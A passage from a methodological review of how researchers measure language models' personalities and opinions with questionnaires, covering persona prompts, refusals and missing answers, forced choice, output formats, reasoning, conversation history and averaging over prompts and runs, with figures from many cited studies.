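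This position answers the objection that the researchers have mistaken a text generator for a person. It also allows a fair comparison between models, because every model received the same 1,250 combinations. Median agreeableness on the BFI rose from 3.33 in Flan-PaLM 8B to 3.67 at 62 billion parameters and 3.89 at 540 billion. This is a real difference in how the three models answer for one set of characters, though a different set could produce different medians.

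The reliability figures don't show whether the default model has a stable trait, because every one of the 1,250 combinations included a biography. The high coefficients show that a large instruction-tuned model can answer hundreds of items in a way that fits a description it is given. The base models lacked this ability, but a model that has it could still rate itself differently each time someone reworded the question.

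### With and without a persona

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) directly compared the same models' answers with and without a persona. In December 2025, they gave a 12-item index of ADHD symptoms, scored from 0 to 36, to seven models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS 120B. The personas described low, moderate or high levels of ADHD characteristics, each in three wordings, and a default condition had no persona. Each model answered about 50 times per condition and wording.

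| Condition | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 14.7 | 4.45 |
| Low | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 3.99 |
| High | 29.0 | 2.59 |

The scores were closer together with a persona, especially an extreme one. But these standard deviations pool all seven models, so they mix each model's own fluctuations with differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a standard deviation of 0.88 by default and between 0.80 and 1.21 with a persona, so personas hardly helped it. DeepSeek V3.2, at 6.28 by default, could have improved far more. The standard deviation for the low persona is small partly because scores can't fall below zero.

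Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attribute 92.3 per cent of the variance in self-reports to the persona, 0.5 per cent to its wording and 0.3 per cent to the choice of model. The persona's share is high partly because the personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones. The 0.5 per cent figure understates the effect of wording, because the statistical model fits only one shift per wording across all personas, so opposite shifts partly cancel out. For the moderate persona, the average score was 21.1 when the prompt described the characteristics in ordinary text and 15.1 when it gave them as ratings on a seven-point scale. For the high persona, the ratings produced the higher average, 30.1 compared with 28.2 for ordinary text.

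The personas also nearly supplied the answers. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues wrote them from the diagnostic criteria for ADHD, and the questionnaire asks about ADHD symptoms. This may be why the self-reports barely changed between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation, even though model ratings of the conversation showed the high and moderate personas fading. *The Personality Trap* (2026) shows this circularity more clearly. In it, models wrote personas to match scores on a short personality questionnaire, the EPQR-A, and then answered the same questionnaire as those personas. The resulting scores had fairly small errors, but the persona descriptions closely mirrored some of the questionnaire's items.

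Personas that give only demographic facts have much less effect. In *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026) had models complete wellbeing questionnaires as randomly generated personas. Demographics alone explained no meaningful variance in depression scores, whereas neuroticism, one of the personas' defining traits, was among the strongest predictors. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compares how Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B answer World Values Survey questions with and without demographic details in the prompt. It defines reliability as agreement with real American respondents. Adding the details changed most answers little and did not consistently improve agreement.

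### Measuring a model and shaping one

Researchers also use personas to deliberately change a model's answers, which is called shaping. Serapio-García and colleagues did this by adding trait adjectives to the biographies, with qualifiers that set the trait to one of nine levels. At level 4 for extraversion, the character is "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent" and so on, and at level 9 it is extremely extraverted, energetic and talkative. Combining nine levels of five traits with the 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts.

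In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the prompted level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's median scores moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, while Mistral 7B Instruct's moved by only 0.78. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt targeted that trait alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it targeted all five.

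Shaping a model with a persona succeeds when its questionnaire score follows the prompt. The same result should worry anyone trying to measure the default model, because a few adjectives can move the score across almost the whole scale.

The researchers then had four models write social media posts under the shaping prompts and used separate software to rate the personality in the posts. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The adjectives clearly affected the posts as well as the questionnaire answers. But the same adjectives shaped both the scores and the posts, and the trait levels they described ranged from extremely low to extremely high, which raises a correlation above what an ordinary sample of people would give. A claim about the default model would need evidence that its scores predict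 differences in behaviour that no prompt had described.

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) studied how changing a model's traits affects its performance and safety. *Beyond Persona Prompting* tries to avoid prompt sensitivity by replacing the written persona with a trained numerical input fitted to human personality scores.

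Whether a persona distorts a measurement also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. If a company's chatbot always runs with the same persona in its prompt, it makes sense to test the model with that persona, because users never interact with the model without it. A developer who wants to know how the default model describes itself has to leave the persona out and make the answers more consistent in some other way.

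## Do instructions that prevent refusals and fix the answer format help?

Instructions that prevent refusals or fix the answer format produce usable answers to more questions, and a fixed format can make those answers more consistent. But both kinds of instruction can also change what a model answers. They matter most for the default model, which often declines to describe itself or gives a reply that fits none of the options.

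### Why models decline

Developers train chat models to be neutral on matters of opinion, but most questionnaires ask for a subjective answer. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this conflict with a question about whether one would rather make new friends at a party or talk to old ones. A model may reply that an AI assistant can't attend parties, or that both options are equally valuable, and neither reply can be scored for extraversion.

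Few unusable replies are outright refusals. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 unusable replies to political statements from ten models released in 2023. The model refused to answer in only six, but in 95 it stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides.

Newer models differ widely in how often they give usable answers. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about outcomes such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol always gave a usable answer. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63.3 per cent of the time and refused 18.4 per cent of the time. Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, gave usable answers 37.1 per cent of the time, mainly because its other replies were malformed or ran past the length limit. Across models, the share of usable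 answers was lower when the question asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes (71.9 per cent) than when the format described an outcome's intensity in words (92.3 per cent).

### What missing answers do to a score

Suppose a model answers only the flattering items on the BFI's neuroticism scale. The replies below are invented, and the last column shows which ones the researcher would receive.

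| Item | Keying | Reply | Value after keying | Received? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is relaxed, handles stress well | reverse | 4 | 2 | yes |
| Is emotionally stable, not easily upset | reverse | 4 | 2 | yes |
| Remains calm in tense situations | reverse | 5 | 1 | yes |
| Is depressed, blue | forward | 2 | 2 | no |
| Can be tense | forward | 4 | 4 | no |
| Worries a lot | forward | 4 | 4 | no |
| Can be moody | forward | 3 | 3 | no |
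| Gets nervous easily | forward | 3 | 3 | no |

All eight values average 2.63, but the three the researcher receives average 1.67. Repeating the questionnaire wouldn't reveal the error, because a model that always declines the same items would score 1.67 every time. The three answered items are all reverse-keyed, so a habit of agreeing with everything would also lower the score.

In real data, missing answers also cluster in certain questionnaires. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a neutral prompt, 31 models completed a 100-item personality inventory. Only nine completed an anxiety inventory less than half as long, and only 13 completed an even shorter questionnaire about inner speech.

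Researchers fill or avoid these gaps in several ways, each of which affects the result:

- **Spreading the answer:** Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, counted a reply with no valid option as an equal fraction of every option. In the example, this would put each missing item at 3 and the score at 2.5.
- **Using other models' answers:** Plisiecki and colleagues in effect gave a missing item its average across the other models, which makes a model that declines look more typical than it may be.
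- **Asking again:** *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes resubmitting failed prompts up to five times. A model that declines 80 per cent of the time has a 74 per cent chance of answering at least once in six attempts, so it can end up looking as if it readily gives an opinion.
- **Dropping the question:** The researchers behind *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) excluded questions that at least one model refused completely. This keeps the comparison even but removes some of the most sensitive questions, including one about political position from left to right.

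*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) proposes a statistical model that estimates a language model's tendency to refuse questions separately from the direction of its answers. This is safer than filling in the missing answers, because it treats a refusal as information about the language model.

### A light instruction to answer as a test-taker

Xie and colleagues tried to prevent the gaps instead. Their prompt tells the model to respond as someone taking a psychometric test and to answer from its authentic emotions and thoughts. Unlike longer persona prompts, it describes no particular character. They collected 21 rating-scale questionnaires, with 777 questions and 112 subscales in total. They gave these to six models at temperature zero and averaged five runs. They then used GPT-4o to check whether each rating matched the model's explanation, so they could remove invalid answers. The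 table gives the percentage of valid answers.

| Model | No added instruction | Test-taker instruction | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.52 | 97.70 | 41.18 |
| GPT-4o | 63.71 | 92.22 | 28.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.94 | 77.91 | 27.97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.26 | 96.33 | 9.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.59 | 92.09 | 7.50 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 78.71 | 86.12 | 7.41 |
| Average | 70.12 | 90.40 | 20.28 |

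The instruction helped every model, but most of the average gain came from three of them. Two prompts designed to get around models' safeguards disguised the text of the questions and did worse on average than no instruction. A third told the model to play an elaborate rule-breaking character. It reached 81.49 per cent and produced more valid answers than the light instruction for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

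The stronger argument for the light instruction is that it changed the scores less. It shifted them by an average of 3.3 per cent upward and 2.1 per cent downward, compared with 9.8 and 6.9 per cent for the rule-breaking character. Xie and colleagues calculated the shift for each subscale like this:

shift = sum of (score with instruction − score without it) / (number of items × highest possible score)

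On a five-point scale, 3.3 per cent is about 0.17 points. The shift was below 4 per cent in 86 of the 112 subscales.

However, the formula counts only items that the model answered both with and without the instruction, so it leaves out the answers that the instruction was meant to obtain. Only 56.52 per cent of GPT-4's answers were valid without the instruction, so the comparison must omit at least 43 per cent of them. In the neuroticism example, an instruction that left the three original replies unchanged and added the other five would produce a shift of zero, although the trait score would rise from 1.67 to 2.63. Opposite changes on different items of a subscale also cancel out.

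Xie and colleagues accept that any added prompt introduces some bias, but consider this amount reasonable because people's scores also fluctuate between sittings. They also point out that the scores without the instruction can't be treated as the correct ones when judging the others. Both points are fair, but neither shows how the instruction affected the items that the model had previously declined to answer.

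### More valid answers are not more reliable answers

A model that answers 4 to every item has a valid-answer rate of 100 per cent. Hung found a similar pattern in questions that asked for an exchange rate between outcomes, where every scorable answer from Claude was exactly zero, as were 96 per cent of Gemini's.

*AIPsychoBench* comes closest to testing reliability when it compares languages. Xie and colleagues translated the questions and the instruction from English into seven languages. In 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5 to 20.2 per cent. They attribute this to cultural differences in the training text, though flaws in the translations could also contribute. Either way, the scores still depended on how the researchers asked the question, even with refusals prevented. Similarly, in *Plausible but Not Valid*, a strict answer format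 with retries recovered nearly every reply from simulated respondents, but the models still matched the real people's answers poorly.

The instruction to answer from authentic emotions may also change what the questionnaire measures, because it tells the model to assume it has emotions. Plisiecki and colleagues compared their neutral prompt with two others. One asked for the answers of a typical human, and the other asked the model to answer as itself, using a "functional analog" of whatever human experience the item described. Missing or unusable answers fell from 7.1 per cent with the neutral prompt to 3.1 and 3.3 per cent with the other two. Since both prompts had about the same effect, a complete questionnaire doesn't show whether the answers describe the model or a typical human.

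With the neutral prompt, one dimension explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in the models' questionnaire scores. It partly reflected how readily a model agrees with statements about subjective experience. When the models answered as a typical human, their answers to items on mental imagery, inner speech and empathy varied much less from model to model. Plisiecki and colleagues did not test Xie's wording, but an instruction to answer from authentic feelings would probably affect the same items, and so could hide one of the main differences between models.

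A role can change answers even when no answers are missing. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked models political survey questions in the role of an American voter, then repeated the questions with the role reworded, with no role, and with an instruction to answer as a language model. They measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, which is read like Fleiss's kappa. Across 33 models, kappa averaged 0.77 with the role reworded, 0.72 with no role and 0.62 with the instruction to answer as a language model.

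For Claude Haiku 4.5, the drop came largely from missing answers. GPT-5.4 answered the same number of questions in every version, but its agreement fell from 0.80 with the reworded role to 0.55 when it answered as itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no usable answers in any of these repeats, so a role does not always prevent refusals either.

### Compelling the model to choose

Some instructions go further and require the model to pick one of the listed options. Röttger and colleagues tested this with the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four answer options, none of them neutral. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had forced models to choose. When not forced, Zephyr and three of the four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one only 75.8 per cent of the time.

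The next experiment added four increasingly forceful instructions, from a plain request for the label to warnings that somebody would suffer if the model didn't choose. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The experiment measured only how many answers were valid, so it can't show whether a model changed its position.

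In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B wrote free text about the same statements, for example as a blog post, and GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any statement. This suggests a response bias in at least one of the formats. The free-text prompt also required a clear stance, so neither format shows what the models would have written without that requirement.

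Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes no side by default, the side it takes when forced to choose is weak evidence of its values. Forced answers can reveal a slight leaning in people when a survey leaves out the neutral option. If they did the same for models, the same leaning should appear in both formats, but for about a third of the statements it did not.

Later work has not settled whether fixed options or free-text answers are better. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) uses free-text answers and software that detects their stance. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting findings. One found that answers became almost random after correction for option order and labels, another found that cultural differences were stronger without fixed options, and a third found that the two formats largely agreed.

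### Fixing the format and reading the answer

A fixed format doesn't remove the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers. *My Answer is C*, another study from early 2024, also reports this mismatch on 414 survey questions about public issues. The two disagreed in 66.2 per cent of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3 per cent for Llama 2 70B. Many mismatches were refusals, because the probabilities can favour an option even when the model then declines to answer.

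Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in five of the six models, but showing a sample answer could make things worse. After an example that ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was C for about 85 per cent of questions, compared with 32.1 per cent under a strict instruction without an example. When the researchers shuffled the options, written answers were more consistent than first-token answers in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust. Some of this consistency may come from refusals, since a model that refuses to answer in every option order counts as consistent.

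Ahnert and colleagues did the most thorough follow-up, comparing eight ways of obtaining survey answers. The table covers four of these methods and shows how well each method's answers agreed (Fleiss's kappa) across different option labels and orders, by model size in billions of parameters.

| Method | 1–3 | 7–8 | 32–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, limited to valid options | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
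| Output restricted to one option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Larger models answered about as consistently when they wrote freely as when the software restricted their output, so the restriction itself did not make their answers consistent. Restricting the output takes much less computation, though, and it gave the best match with real people's answers in three of the four surveys. No method worked well for the smallest models. Shen and colleagues, who asked models about their own values instead of having them simulate voters, found large variation with all three methods they compared, including generated text.

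Requiring a format can also make answers more uniform by changing them. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as picking a word or a colour. Asking for the reply in JSON, a standard data format, raised the share of the most common word from 41 to 64 per cent. It also changed 53 per cent of the answers that a model had consistently given in ordinary chat. For example, Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as its colour in chat but always chose it in JSON. Enforcing the format with software made the answers no more uniform than just asking for it.

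Limiting answers to one word had a comparable effect in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), making a model's simulated purchases more sensitive to price. Neither study used personality questionnaires, but both show why researchers shouldn't assume the answer format is neutral. Two models can each be consistent in their own format and still differ only because one replied in JSON and the other in chat.

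## Does reasoning or seeing earlier answers steady the model?

In the largest study of these two methods, reasoning made models' questionnaire answers vary more from run to run. Showing models earlier answers reduced this variation in large models but increased it in small ones.

Researchers expected reasoning, also called chain of thought, to help because the model has to consider what an item means before picking a number. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt asking models that don't reason by default to explain their reasoning before giving a final answer. The prompt was meant to make the answers more accurate and the replies more uniform, but the researchers had to clean the longer replies before scoring them.

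Earlier answers are visible only if the researcher keeps several items in one conversation. *QSTN* (2025), which describes a software package for giving questionnaires to models, distinguishes three arrangements:

- **Single-item:** each item has its own conversation, so the model sees no earlier answers.
- **Sequential:** the items follow one another in a single conversation.
- **Battery:** one prompt contains all the items, and the model answers them in one reply.

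In the last two, a model that has answered that it is talkative can refer to that answer and consistently answer that it is not quiet.

### The PERSIST study

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2026), tested both methods with a framework called PERSIST. Models answered the 71 items of the BFI and the Short Dark Triad one at a time, normally with their earlier answers in view. The researchers varied five things:

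- **Order:** 250 random orders of the items.
- **Wording:** 100 paraphrases of each item, which a Qwen3 model wrote and two of the researchers checked.
- **Persona:** a helpful assistant, a Buddhist monk, a teacher, and two clinical profiles (antisocial and schizophrenia).
- **Reasoning:** on or off, or at low, medium or high effort.
- **Conversation history:** earlier items and answers visible or not.

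Their main measure is the standard deviation of a model's answers to one item across runs. A model that answers 4 in nine runs and 3 in one has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that item.

The abstract reports 25 open models, but the methods section lists 29, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are not open. The abstract's figure is probably left over from the 2025 preprint, which lists 25 models. The published version adds the two Claude models and two sizes of GPT-OSS. Most of the results cover only 23 models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, because the researchers used the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude models only to test reasoning. Only four of the 23 have more than 50 billion parameters.

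### Order, wording and size

Reordering the items was enough to change the answers. Temperature was zero in this experiment, so random sampling can't explain much of the variation. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3.

Tosato and colleagues call this substantial instability, but it is fairly modest for a single item, and a trait score averages several items. If the variation were independent across the BFI's nine agreeableness items, a standard deviation of 0.3 per item would shrink to 0.1 for the trait score. This may be why *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs for whole models' scores. But if an early answer shifts all the later ones in the same direction, the variation is not independent and averaging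 removes much less of it.

Large models' answers may also be steadier partly because their scores are more extreme. The models rated themselves higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and lower on neuroticism and the dark traits, often beyond the usual human range. Answers near the end of a scale can't vary as much, and the researchers acknowledge that this could make a model look steadier even if it is no more stable.

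Paraphrasing the items made the answers of the four largest models vary more than reordering alone did. For the 19 smaller models, the difference was not significant. Answers varied less with the Buddhist monk persona than with the assistant persona, and more with the schizophrenia profile. The preprint's abstract attributes higher variability to "misaligned personas" in general, but its appendix reports no significant change for the antisocial profile.

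The researchers also rewrote the questionnaires to suit a language model. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the rewritten versions were about as unstable as answers to the originals, so the instability doesn't come only from asking a model about human experiences.

### Surer of each answer, less consistent across runs

Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by running GPT-OSS at three levels of reasoning effort and comparing Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models with and without reasoning. Reasoning increased the variation between runs in every family, and in GPT-OSS the variation grew with effort.

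They also measured perplexity, which here is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to its answer. It is 1 when the model is certain and 5 when the model gives all five options equal probability. As expected, higher perplexity went with more variation across model sizes. But reasoning lowered perplexity in GPT-OSS and Qwen3 while variation rose. DeepSeek's perplexity didn't change significantly, and the Claude models' probabilities aren't available.

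The researchers suggest that a model writes different justifications in different runs, which lead to different ratings. The invented example below shows how this could happen with the item "Worries a lot".

| | Without reasoning, either run | With reasoning, run 1 | With reasoning, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | none | It looks for mistakes in its work, which resembles worrying | It has no feelings, so the item hardly applies |
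| Most likely rating | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Probability of that rating | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Perplexity of that rating | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In both reasoning runs the model is almost certain of its rating, yet the two ratings are two points apart. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, can be split to show where the disagreement comes from:

variance of the ratings = average variance given one justification + variance between the average ratings that different justifications produce

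Suppose that without reasoning the remaining probability is split evenly between 2 and 4. The variance is then 0.40, all of it from the first term. With reasoning, suppose each justification appears in half of the runs and the remaining 0.05 of probability falls on 3. The first term drops to about 0.05, but the second is about 0.90. The standard deviation rises from 0.63 to 0.97, even though the probability in each run is more concentrated on one answer. Perplexity misses this increase because it is based on the rating's probability after the justification has been written, so it reflects only the first term.

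It is hard to say how much of the increase comes from reasoning itself. The reasoning comparison used a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models perform poorly at zero. Both sides used the same temperature, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but its standard deviations can't be compared with those from the experiments at temperature zero. At 0.6, a model that replies with a single digit makes one random choice per item, whereas a model that reasons first may make hundreds, so some of the extra variation may depend on the temperature. The researchers also shuffled the items between runs and normally kept earlier answers visible, so a different rating on one item could have affected the ratings that followed.

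The prompt may also have discouraged reasoning. According to the preprint's appendix, it included instructions to reply with only a digit and "Don't overthink it". Asking the model to weigh examples for and against each statement might have produced steadier justifications.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The published text gives significance levels for reasoning but no average increase, and with so many answers even a small change can be significant. In the preprint, which covered fewer models, reasoning increased variation on the rewritten questionnaires but made no significant difference on the originals. Reasoning "consistently" increased variability according to the discussion section, but only in most cases according to the introduction.

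### Later evidence on reasoning

Studies of newer models have more mixed results, but they have models simulate survey respondents and mostly measure how well the answers match those of real people. A model could become steadier without matching people any better, so these results don't directly contradict PERSIST.

*Plausible but Not Valid* compares minimal and high reasoning effort in six models. High effort moved the simulated data closer to the human data for three models and further from it for the other three. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from fifth to third, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's similarity score fell from 0.75 to 0.65. The effort setting had no real effect on one of the six, a version of Grok 4.20 with built-in reasoning, so any change in its score was probably noise.

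The setting also changed some models' answers. GPT-5.4's scores shifted by an average of 0.37 standard deviations and Claude Opus 4.7's by 0.31, compared with about 0.09 when the researchers repeated a run. Claude still had the best match of the six models at both settings, and GPT-5.4 the worst. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which simulated answers matched real people's about equally well at low, medium and high effort.

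Reasoning can help some models with some tasks, but a researcher can't assume that it will. Reasoning effort can also change a score, so two studies of the same model may disagree if they set it differently.

### What earlier answers do to later ones

PERSIST's test of conversation history used the paraphrased items, because question order can't affect answers when the model doesn't see earlier questions and answers. Seeing this history greatly increased variation in the 19 smaller models and reduced it in the four larger ones. The correlation between a model's size and the change in variation was −0.51. This may be because small models are more likely to give an erratic early answer and then build on it, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

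An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Personality at Scale* (Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the effect of seeing earlier answers also depends on how the items are presented. When models answered the BFI in batches of 11 items, keeping earlier batches in the context made the answers more variable. When they answered one item at a time, keeping the history made small models' answers very variable but large models' answers steadier.

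*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. Seven models answered 120 Big Five items, with and without history, in three versions of the prompt that differed in only one respect. The table shows the percentage of items that received the same score in all three versions, first without history and then with it.

| Model | Option order changed | Instruction reworded | Items paraphrased |
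|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.7 → 59.2 | 25.8 → 20.8 | 71.7 → 60.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45.0 → 90.8 | 52.5 → 32.5 | 54.2 → 85.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.7 → 40.8 | 45.8 → 65.8 | 57.5 → 65.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.2 → 43.3 | 25.8 → 32.5 | 28.3 → 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 → 25.8 | 39.2 → 16.7 | 55.0 → 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 → 35.8 | 13.3 → 76.7 | 46.7 → 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.2 → 66.7 | 43.3 → 43.3 | 63.3 after 54.2 |

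Seeing earlier answers improved agreement in most cases. The Llama results for paraphrased items were consistent with PERSIST's, with agreement falling slightly for the 8-billion-parameter model and rising for the two larger ones. The design also favours showing earlier answers, because the items came in the same order each time, so a model that answered the first few items similarly each time continued from a similar conversation. When Sandhan and colleagues changed the item order, trait scores barely changed for the two GPT models but shifted considerably for Gemini and Llama 3.1 8B, especially when items about the same trait were grouped together.

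History also changed the scores, most of all for the two GPT models. To find out which scores were more accurate, Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had already rated. History raised the share of identical answers across runs from about 35 to about 50 per cent but barely improved the match with the human ratings. On the researchers' 100-point measure of that match, the two models scored 67.9 and 68.6 without history, and 68.7 and 68.9 with it. Random answers scored 67.4.

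### Consistency or copying?

A model that can see its earlier answers may give new ones that agree with them because all the answers reflect the same tendency, or because it is continuing a pattern in the text. Language models readily pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and a list of rated items looks much like a set of examples.

Sandhan and colleagues tested this by replacing every earlier answer in the history with the neutral option. Normally, the models chose that option for only two or three of the 120 items. With the altered history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for all 120, copying the earlier answers regardless of the items' content.

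The researchers conclude that the GPT models rely partly on an intrinsic personality. The experiment shows that these models responded to something besides the earlier answers, but that could be the wording of each item or a tendency to avoid the neutral option. An unbroken run of identical answers is also a much stronger pattern than a real questionnaire produces, so the experiment shows that models can copy earlier answers but doesn't measure how much they do so in ordinary use.

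A model can copy an earlier answer in two ways, which reverse-keyed items help to tell apart. Suppose it rates "Is talkative" 4 out of 5 and then reaches "Tends to be quiet". If it copies the number, it answers 4 again, which becomes 2 after reverse scoring and contradicts the first answer. If it copies the meaning, it answers 2, which becomes 4 and matches the first answer.

The second form is harder to detect and can make an unstable model look reliable. Suppose a model's first answer is 4 in one conversation and 2 in another, only because the items came in a different order, and it then keeps every later answer in line with the first. Its extraversion score is 4.0 in one conversation and 2.0 in the other. The answers within each conversation agree completely, so a researcher who ran only one could not tell that the score depended on the first item. Agreement between separate conversations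 that order the items differently is therefore better evidence of a stable tendency. The same problem arises if a researcher follows the questionnaire with a behavioural task in the same conversation, since the model can act in line with the ratings it has just written.

Earlier text can affect answers even when it has nothing to do with the questionnaire. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, the simulated patients' symptom scores rose in four of the five models over nine neutral exchanges within one conversation. But the self-reports that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues collected stayed steady over long conversations.

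### One question per prompt or many

In an appendix to *Beyond BFI*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same BFI items and changed only the number of questions per prompt or whether the conversation history was included. Either change shifted the scores substantially.

Results from Ma and colleagues' own alternative to the BFI, a test in which models label common words "comedy" or "tragedy", also vary with the prompt. When they increased the number of words per prompt from 10 to 100, the share that Llama 3.1 70B labelled "tragedy" in both of two runs fell from 36 to 25 per cent, and the share it labelled "comedy" in both rose from 42 to 49 per cent. Ma and colleagues describe such variations as minor. The share of words that received the same label in both runs hardly changed, at 77 per cent with 10 words and 74 per cent with 100, so repeating the test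 at one batch size would not have revealed that the scores depended on batch size.

The effect also appears in newer models that simulate respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* compares five models' answers to a 68-item survey when it is given in one prompt, split by questionnaire, or split into 12 subscales. Splitting it by questionnaire shifted average scores by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the model. Splitting it into subscales shifted them more, by up to 1.26 standard deviations for Llama 4 Maverick.

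The researchers prefer the single prompt because they think splitting the survey makes the simulated person less consistent. They also hypothesize that within one prompt a model may settle on a rating early and reuse it for similarly worded items. If so, some of the consistency they want to preserve comes from copying, which putting each item in its own conversation would prevent. A researcher studying how a model describes itself during a long conversation has to keep the history, but can vary the item order across several conversations to see how much it affects the score.

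## Does averaging over many prompts and runs solve the problem?

Averaging solves part of the problem. Running one prompt many times averages out random variation between runs, and using many different prompts also reduces the error from any one wording or layout. Neither method removes a bias that all the prompts share.

### Three sources of error

Suppose a researcher gives the default model an extraversion questionnaire once. The score can miss the right value for three reasons:

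- **Sampling error** comes from the random choice of tokens and changes from run to run.
- **Prompt error** comes from the particular wording and layout. It stays the same in every run of one prompt but differs between prompts.
- **Shared bias** affects every run of every prompt, for example because the model prefers flattering answers however the researcher asks.

If the researcher draws prompts independently from all those that would count as equivalent, statistical theory gives the typical error that remains in the average, leaving shared bias aside:

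error = √(prompt SD² / number of prompts + sampling SD² / total number of runs)

The table assumes, for illustration, a prompt standard deviation (SD) of 0.4 and a sampling SD of 0.3 on a five-point scale.

| Design | Total runs | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 run | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 prompt, 30 runs | 30 | 0.40 |
| 16 prompts, 1 run each | 16 | 0.125 |
| 16 prompts, 30 runs each | 480 | 0.10 |

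Thirty runs of one prompt give an error of √(0.16 + 0.09/30), or about 0.40, because repeating the prompt doesn't reduce the 0.16 variance due to prompt choice. One run each of sixteen prompts gives an error of √(0.16/16 + 0.09/16), or 0.125, with about half as many runs. Setting the temperature to zero has much the same limit as repeating one prompt, since it removes most of the sampling error and none of the prompt error.

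If every prompt also inflates the score by 0.5, the average is 0.5 too high in all four designs. With sixteen prompts, the researcher might report a score of 4.0 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.75 to 4.25, when the right value is 3.5. Adding prompts would narrow the interval without removing the 0.5 error.

The formula also underestimates the error if the prompts resemble each other. If the errors of any two prompts correlate at 0.25, sixteen prompts leave an error of 0.23, and adding more can never bring it below 0.20. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does not assume that errors are independent, because repeated prompts to one model may share systematic errors.

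### How much prompts and runs matter in practice

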